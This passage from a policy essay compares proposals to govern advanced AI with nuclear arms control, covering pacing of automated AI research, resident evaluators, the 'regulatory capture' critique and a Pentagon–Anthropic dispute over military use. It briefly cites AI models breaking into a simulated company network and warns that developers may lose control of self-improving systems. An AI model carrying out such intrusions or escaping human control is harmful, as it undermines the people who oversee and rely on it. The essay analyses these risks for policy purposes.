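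The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something similar in their 1972 treaty on missile defence, which barred each from interfering with the satellites and other equipment that the other used to check on it. New START contained the same promise, which lapsed with the treaty. But a state usually notices when someone blinds its satellite, whereas a careful intruder may go unnoticed in a command network for years. Fear of retaliation in kind helped keep gas off the battlefield, but it is a weak restraint on a violation that the victim may never discover. The number of states able to carry out such intrusions is also likely to grow, given how cheaply the best models broke into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network. Each nuclear state would therefore have to rely mainly on its own defences, and could treat an agreement as a modest addition to them.

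### Training much stronger models

The last use is an advance that could improve all the others. It might give a decisive military advantage, and the history of gas and the bomb suggests that decisive weapons are the hardest to limit. But the most advanced developers are concentrated in two countries, and inspectors could detect large training runs more easily than most software activity. Both governments also have reason to fear losing control of what they build.

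In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that developers might be close to automating AI research, which could accelerate progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", as quoted by the Arms Control Association. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed legislation for the leading companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

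Each of these ideas has a fairly close nuclear precedent.

| Proposal | Nuclear precedent | Main difference |
|--|--|--|
| International work on tools for pacing | The 1958 Geneva conference of Western and Soviet-bloc scientists on detecting nuclear tests | A nuclear explosion gives off signals that other countries can measure |
| Evaluators inside companies | Resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants | Engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands AI models |
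| Government power to block training | Licences for nuclear reactors | A reactor's designers know roughly what it will do before they switch it on |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days | The pause in nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 | American law would not bind Chinese companies |

Amodei's proposals mostly resemble the regulation of nuclear power, which one country can adopt alone. They would make accidents in American laboratories less likely, but would not assure either the United States or China that the other was holding back. The letter comes closer to arms control because it asks for an international effort. The scientists who met in Geneva in 1958 did not settle how to detect every underground test, but their conference helped start formal negotiations and a pause in testing.

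That pause also shows the risk of waiting. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union started again, and within two months it had exploded the largest bomb ever tested. In AI, how much ground a developer loses by waiting depends on how fast its rivals move. At the pace METR measured, a competitor that carried on for 60 to 90 days could lengthen its models' time horizon by roughly 45 to 75 percent. A developer with a six-month lead could wait that long once and stay ahead. If it had to wait with every generation of models, the follower would soon catch up unless it had to wait too. Even then, the leader might consider the delay worthwhile if it revealed a dangerous flaw.

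Axios's *AI leaders beg* reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Economists use the term for rules that end up serving the companies they were supposed to restrain. Established companies such as Anthropic can afford evaluators and long risk assessments, but a new competitor may not be able to. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September, but their support does not answer Sacks's objection, because they also run leading AI companies. Applying the rules only above a very high level of computing power would answer it better, because the rules would then cover the companies asking for them and exempt smaller ones. Sacks's objection is also about who benefits from the rules and does not address whether automated AI research is dangerous, so these companies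 could profit from the rules and still be right that they are needed.

### Who decides

Governments built and owned nuclear weapons from the start, so disputes about controlling them have mostly concerned which official should decide on their use. Gibbons compares the American president's sole authority over launch with company heads' control of AI models. Gibbons notes that members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, that polls find most Americans uncomfortable with one person having such authority, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree to a launch.

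In *IV. The Project*, from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the government will have to take charge of superintelligence, because "you can't have random CEOs" with "the nuclear button". But that might only move control from a few company heads to one president. The bills Gibbons describes suggest that many people would not consider this much safer.

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether the company could restrict military use of its AI model, Claude. According to Axios, the dispute arose from the military's use of Claude in the January raid to seize the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, reportedly warned that he could use the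 Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make the company hand over its technology. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages others from using a supplier in defence work.

In August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

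There are reasonable arguments both for and against letting AI companies limit how the military uses their systems. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a company, and a general needs to know that a supplier will not change a system in the middle of a war. The contractors who assembled nuclear warheads had no say in where they were aimed. But companies are normally free to refuse uses of their products that they consider dangerous. If the government can punish them for refusing, it removes one of the few checks on military AI that exist until Congress or a treaty provides another.

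A single company's refusal is also a weak form of arms control, because the Pentagon could turn to another supplier. Musk's company xAI has agreed to let the military use its model, Grok, in classified systems. Chemical exporters had the same problem before the Australia Group. AI companies could try to adopt common terms for military use, though a government that had just punished one company for its terms would probably resist them. Congress could set terms for all suppliers by law. It has already done so in part for nuclear weapons. A provision of the defence act for 2025, quoted by the Arms Control Association, makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.
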